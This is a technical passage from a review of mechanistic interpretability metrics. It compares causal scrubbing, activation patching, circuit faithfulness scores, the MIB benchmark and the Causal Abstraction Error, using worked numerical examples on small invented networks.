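The researchers were dissatisfied with the 91% result because they had exempted four heads from the test to get it. They preferred the 86% version because it made a more specific claim about what three of those heads do. That choice is sensible, but it depends on their judgement of how much added specificity justifies a five-point drop.

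All these scores come from text that ends in tokens after which repetition is often useful. The hypotheses scored lower when tested on every token. Some of the people behind the standard account guessed roughly the right range for the 35% score when the researchers described the experiment to them. Presumably they had always meant the account as a simplification, and the score measured how much it left out.

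### Errors that cancel

In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer and colleagues applied the method to small programs whose workings they knew, to find out when it can be trusted. It did well on a program that adds four digits in a fixed order. They tested all 24 orders as hypotheses. Orders that amounted to the same calculation had about the same loss, and hypotheses with more wrong steps had higher loss.

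The method failed, however, on a program that makes mistakes. The program adds up a list of digits and a final number that is either 1 or −1, but its total is always 2 too high. The false hypothesis is that the final number doesn't matter, so scrubbing replaces it at random:

- Half of the time the replacement is the same number, and the error is still 2.
- A quarter of the time −1 replaces 1. This makes up for the program's mistake, and the error is 0.
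- A quarter of the time 1 replaces −1, and the error is 4.

The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. If the experimenter measured squared error instead, the average would rise from 4 to 6, but the hypothesis would still recover about 96% of the loss for lists of three digits.

In a second example, the correct answer is 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match, but the program outputs the first bit, so half its answers are wrong. The hypothesis that it outputs the second bit also gives an error rate of one half, and Scheurer and colleagues count this as another case of 100% loss recovered. But loss recovered is strictly undefined here, because the program does no better than shuffled outputs and the formula divides zero by zero.

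This kind of cancellation is more likely when a network performs poorly, because replacements then have more chances to correct its mistakes. Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at the loss on each input instead of the average. In the first example, the error changes by 2 on half of the runs, which shows that the final number matters. They report that Redwood's researchers had also started looking at individual losses.

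A false hypothesis can even make a network look better than it is. The appendix describes a guessing game in which a network has to name the last digit of a scrambled binary number, which it cannot work out. In easy rounds a correct guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, so the network guesses. In hard rounds a correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 20, so it answers "I don't know". Its average score is 0.25 points per round.

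Now suppose the hypothesis is that the network knows the answer in hard rounds. For each hard round, scrubbing draws replacements from other rounds with the same hypothesized output. Half of those are easy rounds in which the network happened to guess that digit. Choosing replacements this way lets in the correct answer, which raises the average score to about 2.6. A hypothesis about belief could go wrong in the same way if its Belief variable were defined by the actual weather and the network had no way of knowing it.

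### The same answers by a different route

Scheurer and colleagues also object that scrubbing cannot distinguish hypotheses with the same input-output behaviour. Quicksort and mergesort, for example, both sort lists. A hypothesis with a single variable for "the sorted list" will score equally well whichever procedure the network uses, so a researcher with quicksort in mind could easily take the score as support for quicksort.

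A reply under the post narrowed this objection, and its authors accepted the clarification. If the hypothesis has separate variables for the steps of quicksort but the network uses mergesort, scrubbing will swap activations that are not interchangeable, and performance will drop. The method therefore tests how the network computes its output, but only in as much detail as the hypothesis specifies. This detail matters a great deal for mental states, since someone who thinks a belief must interact with desires cannot test this with a hypothesis whose only variable is the final action.

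### What a passed test supports

In response to the false positives, one of the method's creators said he regretted presenting scrubbing as a test of whether a hypothesis is true. He suggested thinking of it instead as working out one very demanding prediction of the hypothesis, namely that average performance will survive every permitted replacement at once. Because false hypotheses can make true predictions, a good score does not prove the hypothesis, though a bad score still counts against it.

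This reading also answers a complaint that scrubbing is too strict. He argued that if the network has the structure the hypothesis describes, the replacements should be harmless. That is right for an exact hypothesis, but when a role has exceptions, they accumulate. If a run makes 40 replacements and each has an independent 1% chance of spoiling the answer, about a third of runs will go wrong. A component that fills its role almost perfectly could therefore score poorly.

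The same researcher proposed looking for the worst set of permitted replacements instead of making all of them. Scheurer and colleagues thought this would catch their examples of cancellation but give a less informative measure of how wrong a hypothesis is. The appendix has a related proposal, in which an opponent adds details to the hypothesis and the researchers check whether the score changes. If it does, the original hypothesis left out something important. They had not solved the case in which the opponent wants to divide up the network in an incompatible way.

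Other commenters suggested that, instead of using loss, the method should compare the scrubbed network's outputs directly with those of the intact network, which would expose many changes that cancel in the average. Redwood's researchers objected that a hypothesis would then have to explain random noise as well. An untrained network also produces outputs, and nobody needs to explain why it produces those particular ones. A critic answered that what looks like noise on one dataset may be a mechanism that matters on another.

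Which side is right depends on what the hypothesis is meant to explain. If it is meant to explain why a network performs well on average, noise is a distraction. But a causal role concerns what a state does in each situation, so someone who claims that a component is a belief should want the direct comparison. Even the direct comparison can miss components whose contributions cancel. If three components contribute f, f and −f to an output, a hypothesis that mentions only the first matches the output perfectly.

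### Later use

A few months after publication, one of the authors commented on Redwood Research's post that his biggest regret was thinking he knew how to interpret the scores. He would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it had scored 95%, but the team's scores were much lower, and he could not tell whether the explanations were nearly good enough or practically useless. He proposed using the score to search for explanations, but judging them by whether they help with some further task, such as finding inputs that fool the network.

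In a later review under the post, Buck Shlegeris, who helped create the method, called it the most reasonable metric of its kind "by a pretty large margin". He also said its negative results were part of why the team gave up interpretability research. In his view, nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of anything beyond a toy model. He thought few people had adopted the method because it is annoying to implement and makes their explanations look bad. Another commenter pointed to some successes on small models, including an explanation of how a network does modular arithmetic that held up well. A researcher who co-wrote ACDC, a program that searches for the parts of a network responsible for a task, named causal scrubbing as an inspiration.

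Causal scrubbing did not become the standard check Redwood had hoped for. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of the field, still found that most studies evaluate their explanations ad hoc. Shlegeris gave up on faithful explanations, but the field as a whole did not. In the 2025 journal version of *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues define mechanistic interpretability by the search for understandable algorithms that faithfully simplify what a network does. Much recent work in that tradition, such as the 2025 and 2026 experiments on arithmetic and logic in GPT-2 small, scores hypotheses by interchange interventions rather than by loss recovered.

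## Activation patching: how much of an output difference one component restores

In activation patching, researchers copy a component's activation from one run of a network into another and measure how far the output moves, often to find which parts of the network to study more closely. Unlike interchange interventions and causal scrubbing, this doesn't require a high-level model written in advance. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists "interchange intervention" as another name for the technique, because the copying is the same. But IIA compares the new output with the high-level model's prediction, whereas a patching score compares it only with the network's unpatched outputs on the two prompts.

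### Restoring and spoiling

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain the procedure with two prompts about landmarks. The network should complete the clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", with "Paris" and the corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", with "Rome".

1. Run the clean prompt and save the activations.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record the output.
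3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but set one component to its saved value from the clean run.

If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component matters to the difference between the two prompts. Repeating the last step for every component shows where the network processes that difference.

Researchers can also copy a component's activation from the corrupted run into the clean one and check whether the network loses the answer "Paris". Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising and the reverse denoising, and stress that the two can give quite different results. Denoising tests whether the component's clean activation is sufficient to restore the answer, while noising tests whether that activation is necessary to keep it.

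The umbrella task shows why. Suppose the clean prompt has a rainy forecast and a traveller who wants to keep dry, and the corrupted prompt has a dry forecast and a traveller who wants to get soaked. Packing an umbrella requires both rain and the wish to keep dry. Restoring the Belief component alone therefore has no effect, because the wish is still wrong, but spoiling it alone is enough to lose the answer. If either of two components were enough for the answer, the results would be reversed:

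| How the two components combine | Restore one in the corrupted run | Spoil one in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | No effect | Answer lost |
| Either is enough | Answer restored | No effect |

The case in the second row occurs in real language models. Some attention heads do little until researchers disable the heads that normally do a job, and then they take over part of that job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that these backup heads make up for about 70% of the loss. If so, spoiling a head would reveal only about 30% of its contribution.

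A component can be sufficient to restore an output even when the network also needs other components to produce it. In an invented example from the same guide, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and predicts "Prize". The network needs the head and both words to make this prediction, but restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize" because the neuron's clean activation already contains the result of everything before it.

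The choice of prompts limits what patching can find. With one prompt about Angela Merkel and another about Joe Biden, it can find components that distinguish the two leaders, but it will miss those whose activation depends only on whether the sentence is about a political leader. If two umbrella prompts differ only in the forecast, the Desire component has the same activation in both runs, so patching it changes nothing, even though the decision to pack depends on it.

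### Three scores for a patch

Most of the evidence about these scores comes from one task, indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John then gives a drink to someone. The right answer is "Mary", the name that isn't repeated. One way to corrupt the prompt is to replace the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer.

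A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. GPT-2 small's average logit difference on IOI is about 3.5, which *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) converts to the right name being about 33 times as probable as the wrong one.

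Let r be the clean prompt's answer, r′ the corrupted prompt's answer, and LD the logit of r minus the logit of r′. The usual scores for restoring a component are:

normalized logit difference = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

change in probability = P_patched(r) − P_corrupted(r)

change in KL divergence = D(P_clean ‖ P_corrupted) − D(P_clean ‖ P_patched)

The KL divergence D(P ‖ Q) measures how far the probability distribution P is from the distribution Q. It is the sum of P(t) · log(P(t)/Q(t)) over all tokens t, and it is zero only if P and Q are identical.

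The normalized logit difference is high if a component favours the right answer over the wrong one. A head that raises the logits of all names equally scores zero, so the measure is useful for studying how the network chooses between two names. But the score also rises if a patch merely breaks the network. If the logit difference is 3.5 in the clean run and −3.5 in the corrupted run, a patch that destroys the network's preference and leaves the names tied scores 50%, although it has restored no knowledge of the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda, who otherwise trust this score most, therefore recommend checking the two answers separately.

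The change in probability measures only the right answer, and its size depends heavily on the starting probability. Adding 2 to the answer's logit can raise its probability by one percentage point or by 40. Probability also can't fall below zero, which can hide components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two heads that consistently work against the right name. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, that name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so restoring such a head could lower the average by at most 0.03. Restoring one of the two heads lowered it by 0.022, which was below the detection cutoff of 0.027. Logit difference and KL divergence detected both heads.

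KL divergence compares whole output distributions, so it reflects the effects of harmful components as well as helpful ones. It also reflects changes unrelated to the task, such as a shift in probability from one wrong word to another.

A normalized score can fall outside the range from 0 to 100% because the clean and corrupted runs are only reference points. It is below 0 if the patched run favours the wrong answer more than the corrupted run does, for instance because the restored head is harmful. It is above 100% if the patched run favours the right answer more than the clean run does.

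When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt by swapping the repeated name, restoring a group of heads that steer attention away from that name gave a score of 104%. When they added random noise to the name instead, restoring the same heads gave only 49%. The noise apparently disrupted later heads too, so the clean activations no longer had their normal effect.

### Circuits

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers claim is responsible for a task. Wang and colleagues proposed one for IOI with 26 attention heads. Some detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. The paper judges the circuit by three criteria:

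- Faithfulness: the circuit alone does the task as well as the whole network.
- Completeness: the circuit contains every component that the network uses for the task.
- Minimality: the circuit contains no component that is irrelevant to the task.

The whole network is trivially faithful and complete, so researchers also require a circuit to be minimal. They require completeness because a circuit could leave out the backup heads and still be faithful, since those heads do little in normal runs. If an experimenter disables the heads that copy the name, in both the circuit and the whole network, the backup heads take over in the network, but a circuit without them has no heads to replace the disabled ones. Wang and colleagues included the backup heads, and their circuit did much better than a simpler faithful one, but it still failed the hardest tests.

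As with causal scrubbing, a circuit can also score high on faithfulness because its omissions cancel out. For example, a circuit that omits some of the helpful heads and all of the harmful ones may match the whole network exactly.

### What replaces a removed component

To run a circuit alone, researchers ablate, or remove, everything else, but the network still needs a value for each removed activation. Using zero is simple, but later parts of the network may depend on the activation's usual level. Using the activation's mean over many prompts removes what varies between them and keeps what they share, such as the fact that the next word should be a name. Resampling, as in causal scrubbing, uses the activation from another prompt.

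Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compared these replacements on IOI by removing single components and measuring how far the network's predictions moved from the original ones. They also trained a constant for each component to do as little damage as possible. In their account, a replacement does harm in two ways: it deletes information, and it may insert false information, which they call spoofing. A resampled activation, for example, may indicate the wrong name. For the median component, their ratios imply the following:

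| Replacement | Damage relative to the best constant |
|---|---|
| Zero | 9.0 times |
| Activation from a random prompt | 5.6 times |
| Mean | 3.0 times |
| Activation from the same sentence with other names | 1.1 times |

The best constant contains no information about the current prompt, so it removes as much information as a zero does. Most of the damage from zeros must therefore come from something other than the loss of information. The choice of replacement value also affects which components look important. Rankings based on zeros correlated at only 0.59 with rankings based on the same sentence with other names, compared with 0.91 for rankings based on the best constant.

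The score of a whole circuit is just as sensitive to how the test is run. Wang and colleagues' circuit recovered 87% of the network's logit difference. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test with small changes. Replacing activations with resampled ones gave lower scores than replacing them with means, and ablating at every word position gave lower scores than ablating only where the circuit description called for it. Removing connections between components instead of whole components gave much higher scores. The version closest to the original hypothesis, which removed connections at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%.

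The score also depends on when the averaging is done. Suppose the whole network's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.5 out of 2.5, or 100%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first, and Miller and colleagues got much higher scores by averaging the percentages. On a few single prompts the score reached tens of thousands of percent, probably because the network barely preferred either name and the formula divided by almost zero.

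Each replacement tests a slightly different claim, so no single correct replacement can remove this sensitivity. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network whose program they knew. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. The connection looks irrelevant under resampling, which leaves that information intact, but essential when its values are replaced with zeros, which destroys the information. Three algorithms that search for circuits had seemed to make mistakes on this network, but all three found the circuit perfectly when judged against the connections that matter under resampling.

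### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) so that researchers could compare methods using the same prompts, replacement prompts and metrics. The benchmark keeps some test data private. Its four main tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The networks are GPT-2 small and three newer language models with up to eight billion parameters.

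One track compares methods for finding circuits. It defines faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, C the circuit, N the whole network and ∅ the network with every component ablated. Researchers had used "faithfulness" for two different goals, so the benchmark has two scores, each combining circuits of many sizes. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average of f, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average distance between f and 1, so it also penalizes a circuit that outperforms the network.

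The best method overall estimates the effects of all the connections from the network's gradients, which indicate how the output would respond to small changes, instead of patching each connection in turn. On IOI, its CMD was 0.04 or less for all four networks, compared with about 0.7 for randomly chosen circuits. On the harder science questions, its CMD was 0.22. Patching every connection individually scored 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few prompts for this slow method, and that testing connections one at a time can miss how they work together.

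These averages give little weight to small circuits, the ones a person could hope to understand. Circuits with up to 5% of the connections get only 5% of the weight in the CMD. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at 2% of the connections and everything from 5% upwards would score about 0.035, close to the best results. Small circuits can be poor. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports IOI circuits with 5% of GPT-2's connections. One had a faithfulness of −0.12 on the kind of sentence used to find it, and another, found on sentences with three people, scored −0.85 on such sentences.

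The other track tests whether a method can find the component that carries a given variable, and scores it by interchange interventions, mostly as IIA. It adds a dataset about the countries, continents and languages of cities. Distributed alignment search did best. It trains a change of coordinates until swaps of the resulting component match the high-level model. Features from sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting activations into many parts without a hypothesis, did no better than ordinary neurons.

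Later in 2025, researchers entered new methods in a public competition on the same benchmark, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe. For Llama-3.1, the IIA percentages were as follows, with the average over layers first and the best layer in brackets:

| Variable | Alignment search | Best new method |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to a multiple-choice question | 94 (100) | 95 (100) |
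| Position of that answer | 77 (91) | 81 (94) |
| City's continent | 75 (83) | 84 (89) |
| City's language | 63 (70) | 72 (79) |
| City's country | 58 (64) | 70 (79) |
| Carried digit in addition | 54 (65) | 53 (65) |

The benchmark leaves out prompts that the network gets wrong, so arithmetic mistakes can't explain the low score for the carried digit. Either Llama adds without a separate variable for the carry, or the methods failed to find one. The new methods allow more flexible, non-linear mappings, which Arad and colleagues warn may learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the network.

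Gains in the circuit track were small where scores were already close to perfect. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the best CMD among the listed methods fell from 0.03 to 0.02. One entry, which combined several methods, reached a CPR of 2.43 on the same task, meaning that its circuits on average preferred the right name well over twice as strongly as the whole network did. These circuits are useful for finding helpful components, but they describe what the network does poorly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) used the track to test relevance patching, another fast way to estimate a patch's effect.

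### Important, but for what?

A component can matter to one task because it matters to almost every task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for circuits in five language models on six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions. They set each circuit to zero and measured how much accuracy fell on its own task and on the others. For circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks (the parts that process each position separately), removing a task's own circuit usually lowered accuracy more than removing random components. But it lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With relevance patching, the gap was 5.4 points.

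Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's prompts made up only about 4% of a typical prompt's circuit. The choice of method also made such a large difference that the two methods' circuits for the same task had less in common than the gradient method's circuits for different tasks.

Even a component that matters to only one task may carry any of several variables. Suppose two umbrella prompts differ only in the forecast, and copying one component's activation from the rainy run into the dry run restores the whole preference for packing. That component might carry the forecast, the mere mention of rain, the decision to pack or a push towards the word "umbrella". Any of these could score 100%, because they all lie between the forecast and the answer. Telling them apart requires swaps for which these possibilities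 predict different outputs, as with the question about wet pavements.

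## Why the metrics give different scores to the same hypothesis

IIA, loss recovered and the normalized logit difference can give very different scores to the same hypothesis about the same network, even when the experiments are done correctly. An invented network with two paths to its answer is small enough to show all three calculations in full.

### One network, three scores

The network has to report a fact r, which is +1 for half of the inputs and −1 for the other half. Two components, h and g, both carry r, so h = g = r on every ordinary input. The network computes

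z = 3h + 2g

and answers "yes" if z is above zero and "no" if it is below. z is also the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". The hypothesis is that h alone carries r, so g is unmapped.

To find the IIA, the experimenter takes h from a source input and leaves g at its base value. Four combinations are equally common:

| r on source | r on base | z | Network | High-level model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
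| +1 | +1 | 3 + 2 = 5 | yes | yes |
| +1 | −1 | 3 − 2 = 1 | yes | yes |
| −1 | +1 | −3 + 2 = −1 | no | no |
| −1 | −1 | −3 − 2 = −5 | no | no |

The network's answer matches the prediction every time, so the IIA is 100%.

For activation patching, let r be +1 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run, which makes z equal to 5 and −5. Copying h from the clean run into the corrupted one gives 3 − 2 = 1. The share of the logit difference restored is

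(1 − (−5)) / (5 − (−5)) = 6/10 = 60%

For causal scrubbing, the experimenter replaces h with its activation on another input with the same r, which changes nothing, and takes g from a random input. With the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−rz)), there are two equally common cases:

- If g agrees with r, rz is 5 and the loss is 0.0067, the same as for the intact network.
- If g disagrees with r, rz is 1 and the loss is 0.3133.

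The scrubbed loss is the average, 0.1600. Shuffling the outputs sets the 0% point. Half of the shuffled outputs are right, with a loss of 0.0067, and half are confidently wrong, with a loss of 5.0067, which averages 2.5067. So

loss recovered = (2.5067 − 0.1600) / (2.5067 − 0.0067) = 2.3467/2.5 = 93.9%

Exchanging the weights gives z = 2h + 3g. The network still gives the same answers, with the same confidence, on every ordinary input. But when h and g disagree, z now has the sign of g. The two middle rows of the table become 2 − 3 = −1 and −2 + 3 = 1, so both predictions fail and the IIA is 50%. Patching h gives 2 − 3 = −1, which restores (−1 + 5)/10 = 40%. In a scrubbed run with the wrong g, rz is −1 and the loss is 1.3133. The average loss is 0.6600, so loss recovered is (2.5067 − 0.6600)/2.5 = 73.9%.

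| Score for "h alone carries r" | z = 3h + 2g | z = 2h + 3g |
|---|---|---|
| IIA | 100% | 50% |
| Logit difference restored | 60% | 40% |
| Loss recovered | 93.9% | 73.9% |

### Decisions and margins

IIA counts decisions, and a component decides every answer if it has slightly more than half of the total weight but none if it has slightly less. If h had a weight of 2.51 and the other component 2.49, exchanging the weights would lower the IIA from 100% to 50%. The patching score would fall only from 50.2% to 49.8%, because it measures h's share of the weight.

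Each score reflects something true. In the first network, h settles every answer, so anyone predicting answers after a swap can ignore g. But h doesn't carry r alone, and the 60% score reflects this.

Loss recovered also depends on margins, but it weights them unevenly. The swaps and the scrubbed runs put the first network into the same four states, so the gap between 100% and 93.9% comes entirely from the smaller margins. In the second network, the scrubbed answers are right only half the time, no better than chance. The loss recovered is still 73.9%, because the wrong answers are less confident than those in the shuffled baseline. Always giving "yes" a probability of one half would score 72.5% on the same scale.

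### Averages and single cases

In the second network, all swaps between inputs with the same r succeed and all others fail, so the IIA of 50% reflects how often the two kinds of pair occur. Suppose r were +1 for 90% of inputs. Base and source would then agree 82% of the time, and the IIA would rise to 82% although the network had not changed. The patching score would stay at 40%, because it uses only pairs that differ. Loss recovered would stay at 73.9%, because the scrubbed loss and the shuffled baseline shrink together.

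The averages also don't show how unevenly scrubbing affects the runs. In the second network, it leaves half of them unchanged and raises the loss in the other half to almost 200 times the intact network's.

### What happens to the unmapped component

IIA leaves the unmapped component, g, at its base value, while causal scrubbing resamples it. In the two-path network, both methods make h and g disagree half of the time, IIA by changing h and scrubbing by changing g. Scrubbing tests this hypothesis only because it resamples g. If it left g unchanged, its replacements for h would have no effect. Loss recovered would then be 100% for both sets of weights, and would be 100% even if the network ignored h.

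With more than one high-level variable, the two treatments can give different results even for decisions. Suppose a language model uses two routes to decide whether to pack an umbrella. One goes through the Belief and Desire components. The other goes through an unmapped component that computes the decision directly from the text, and it overrides the first whenever they differ. The four combinations of forecast and wish are equally common.

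If the experimenter swaps Belief, the unmapped component keeps the decision for the base prompt. This matches the predicted decision unless the traveller wants to keep dry and the two forecasts differ, which happens a quarter of the time. The IIA is therefore 75%, and swapping Desire gives the same result. In a scrubbed run, the unmapped component supplies the decision from a random prompt. Packing is the right decision for a quarter of prompts, so the random decision is wrong 2 × ¼ × ¾ = 37.5% of the time and right 62.5% of the time.

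Scores also depend on whether the unmapped components take their values from the same random input. Take z = 3h + 2g₁ + 2g₂, where all three components carry r but only h is mapped. If g₁ and g₂ come from one random input, 50% of the scrubbed answers are right and loss recovered is 81.3%. If they come from separate inputs, their values sometimes cancel, and the figures rise to 75% and 89.9%.

The score also depends on where the experimenter draws the boundary of the component. If h and g are parts of the same layer's vector and the experimenter swaps the whole vector, IIA is 100% for both sets of weights, because g is swapped along with h. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) calls such whole-vector swaps "a rather crude baseline", since one vector carries many variables.

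### Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction compared

In a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Erik compares IIA, causal scrubbing and a third method, locally consistent abstraction. The third method learns a translation from activations to high-level values and checks each step of the computation separately. A hypothesis that passes the exact test of causal abstraction also passes IIA and locally consistent abstraction. Otherwise the methods probably can't be ranked from lenient to strict, because each accepts some hypotheses that another rejects.

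| | IIA | Causal scrubbing | Local consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted replacements | Any, with the same swap in the high-level model | Those that leave the high-level model's values unchanged | Any inputs to a single step |
| What has to match | The output | The output | The result of each step |
| How errors count | Case by case | After averaging, so they can cancel | Case by case |
| Computing time as the hypothesis grows | Linear | Exponential in the worst case | Linear, plus learning the translations |

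Local consistency gives a different result again for the two-path network. When all activations come from one input, h, g and the answer always agree, so the hypothesis gets a perfect score with either set of weights. Erik attributes the difference between the metrics to their goals. An explanation passes the local test if its mechanisms exist and are enough to produce the output. IIA and scrubbing are meant to pass only explanations that include every relevant mechanism, though IIA failed to detect g when h had the larger weight. Erik also doubts that a second copy of a mechanism matters if nobody cares about interventions. That doubt carries little weight for a causal role, which concerns what would happen if the state were different.

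The local consistency test catches some errors that IIA and scrubbing miss. If a network and a high-level model both give the same constant output, IIA and scrubbing will accept any intermediate steps the high-level model has before that output. The local test checks those steps, so it can reject invented ones.

Small errors can also grow from step to step. In Erik's example, a network uses 64-bit numbers to simulate a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic. The hypothesis describes the same simulation with 32-bit numbers. The local error at each step is small, but after enough steps the two simulations end in completely different places, so IIA and scrubbing reject the hypothesis.

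Scrubbing can produce states that ordinary swaps cannot. Suppose component A feeds B and C, B feeds C and D, and C feeds D, the output. With ordinary swaps, at most two inputs can influence D at once. Scrubbing gives each path its own copy of the components, so C and D can receive different activations from B, and three inputs can influence D. A commenter replied that these separate copies make hypotheses more expressive rather than making the test stricter, because they let a researcher claim that B matters to C but not to D.

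Early versions of IIA changed only one variable at a time, and Erik shows why that was too lenient. In the example, a network has five components that each check whether a number is between 5 and 10, and it outputs the majority result. The false hypothesis is that two components check only whether the number is at least 5, two check only whether it is at most 10, one checks both, and the output is "true" only if at least four checks pass. A single swap cannot change the output of either the network or the high-level model, so the hypothesis passes every such test. Scrubbing replaces several activations at once. On the inputs 1, 7 and 18, it lowers the average output from 1/3 to 11/48, because the network now outputs "true" for 7 only 11 times out of 16. Current versions of IIA allow several swaps at once and also reject the hypothesis.

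### Ten systems with known explanations

Researchers can check a metric against systems whose correct explanation they already know. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, assembled ten, mapped each one to its explanation by hand, and then broke the explanation, the mapping or the system in various ways:

| System | Known explanation | One of the broken versions |
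|---|---|---|
| Gas of simulated particles | Ideal gas law or Van der Waals equation | Gas too dense for the ideal law |
| Individual predators and prey | Lotka-Volterra population equations | Prey reproduce 1.5 times too fast in the equations |
| Particles diffusing along a line | Heat equation | No diffusion in the equation |
| Vibrating lattice | Two-dimensional heat equation | Diffusion ten times too fast |
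| Magnetic spins of simulated atoms | Ising model on a rigid lattice | Coupling between spins doubled |
| Small transformer compiled from a program | The program, which ranks numbers | Comparison reversed |
| Gene network | A signal in one cell switches on a gene in its neighbours | Mapping points to cells that aren't neighbours |
| Wires of a two-bit adder | Arithmetic on two-bit numbers | OR in place of XOR |
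| Transistor voltages in a half-adder | Logic gates | OR in place of XOR |
| MOS 6502 processor | Its gates or its instruction set | One bit of a register stuck at 0 |

They tested more than 30 metrics, each rescaled so that 0 means no error and 1 the maximum. A good metric had to score at most 0.10 on a correct explanation and at least 0.15 on a broken one. The metrics fell into four families:

- Observational metrics compare outputs on ordinary inputs.
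- Functional metrics compare how outputs respond to changes in the inputs.
- Information-theoretic metrics ask, for instance, whether the high-level variables can be decoded from the system's states.
- Causal metrics intervene inside the system.

Many metrics applied to only a few systems. Several others, including some functional and information-theoretic ones, assigned high error even to correct explanations. Metrics based on causal abstraction, including IIA, applied widely and were best at distinguishing correct explanations from broken ones.

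### The Causal Abstraction Error

Méloux and colleagues also propose a metric of their own, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE). In the notation of exact abstraction, and slightly simplified, it is

CAE = E_{i∼P} [ D( τ(Run(L_i)), Run(H_ω(i)) ) ]

where D is a distance, so 0 is a perfect fit. One version of the test goes as follows:

1. Choose one or more high-level variables at random and a random value for each.
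2. For each value, draw a low-level state that translates to it, and set the mapped components to that state.
3. On some runs, also overwrite the unmapped components with random noise.
4. Run both models and measure the distance between the translated low-level result and the high-level one.

A second version samples the low-level states first and then translates them into high-level states. Unlike IIA, CAE can compare intermediate variables as well as outputs, and it can set components to values that no input produces. The noise also tests whether the unmapped components affect the result. The high-level model has no variable for these components, so any effect they have counts as an error.

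The share of wrong answers depends on the size of the noise. In the two-path network with z = 3h + 2g, replacing g with noise that has a standard deviation of 1 would make 6.7% of answers wrong, while a standard deviation of 3 would make 31% wrong.

The researchers then built six small experiments with errors that don't show up on ordinary inputs, and checked over 100 runs whether each metric could tell the correct version from the broken one:

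| The error | IIA | CAE without noise | CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unmapped resource changes the final number of prey | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Two unmapped variables open a backup path when they differ | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| An intermediate variable has the wrong value, but a later step compensates | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| The high-level model includes an effect that doesn't exist | Caught | Caught | Caught |
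| The high-level model has the wrong rule for a state that no input produces | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| The high-level model omits an effect that exists | Missed | Caught | Caught |

The third difference that IIA misses is less serious than it looks. The system computes m = 2x and then m + 3, while the high-level model computes m = 3x and then ⅔m + 3. Copying m from a run with input 4 gives 11 in both. IIA doesn't check which number stands for which value, so it can't detect the difference. But the high-level model may just be using different units, and a component can carry the forecast on a different scale.

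Two other results seem inconsistent with the definition of IIA. In the last experiment, the system computes m = 2x + 1 and y = 1.5m + 0.5, but in the high-level model m has no effect on y. Copying m from a run with x = 2 into a run with x = 1 gives y = 8 in the system and y = 5 in the high-level model. An ordinary interchange intervention should detect this difference, unless the experimenter swaps only variables that the high-level model treats as causes of the output. In the experiment with a state that no input produces, IIA detected an error it should have missed. Lorenz and Tull show that an interchange test is an exact test restricted to a limited set of states, and activations copied from ordinary runs never include the missing state. These discrepancies don't affect the first two rows, where IIA fails because it never changes the unmapped variables.

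The benchmark didn't include causal scrubbing. Like CAE, scrubbing changes unmapped components, but it uses values from ordinary inputs instead of noise. In the first two experiments, the unmapped variables apparently have no effect until someone disturbs them artificially, so scrubbing would probably miss both errors. Missing them is a fault only if the hypothesis is also meant to cover artificial disturbances.

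### Why a perfect IIA is not a certificate

Méloux and colleagues argue that even an IIA of 100% doesn't establish a causal abstraction, because IIA is based only on outputs and doesn't require a complete translation between activations and high-level values. They also want evidence that the unmapped components have no influence, which is an untested assumption in most existing measures.

This doesn't contradict the result that a score of 100% over all pairs establishes exact abstraction for a high-level model with one intermediate variable, because that result covers only interventions on the mapped component. In the network with z = 3h + 2g, the high-level model correctly predicts every answer after a swap of h. But it doesn't show that g also carries r, or that a large enough change to g would reverse the answer.

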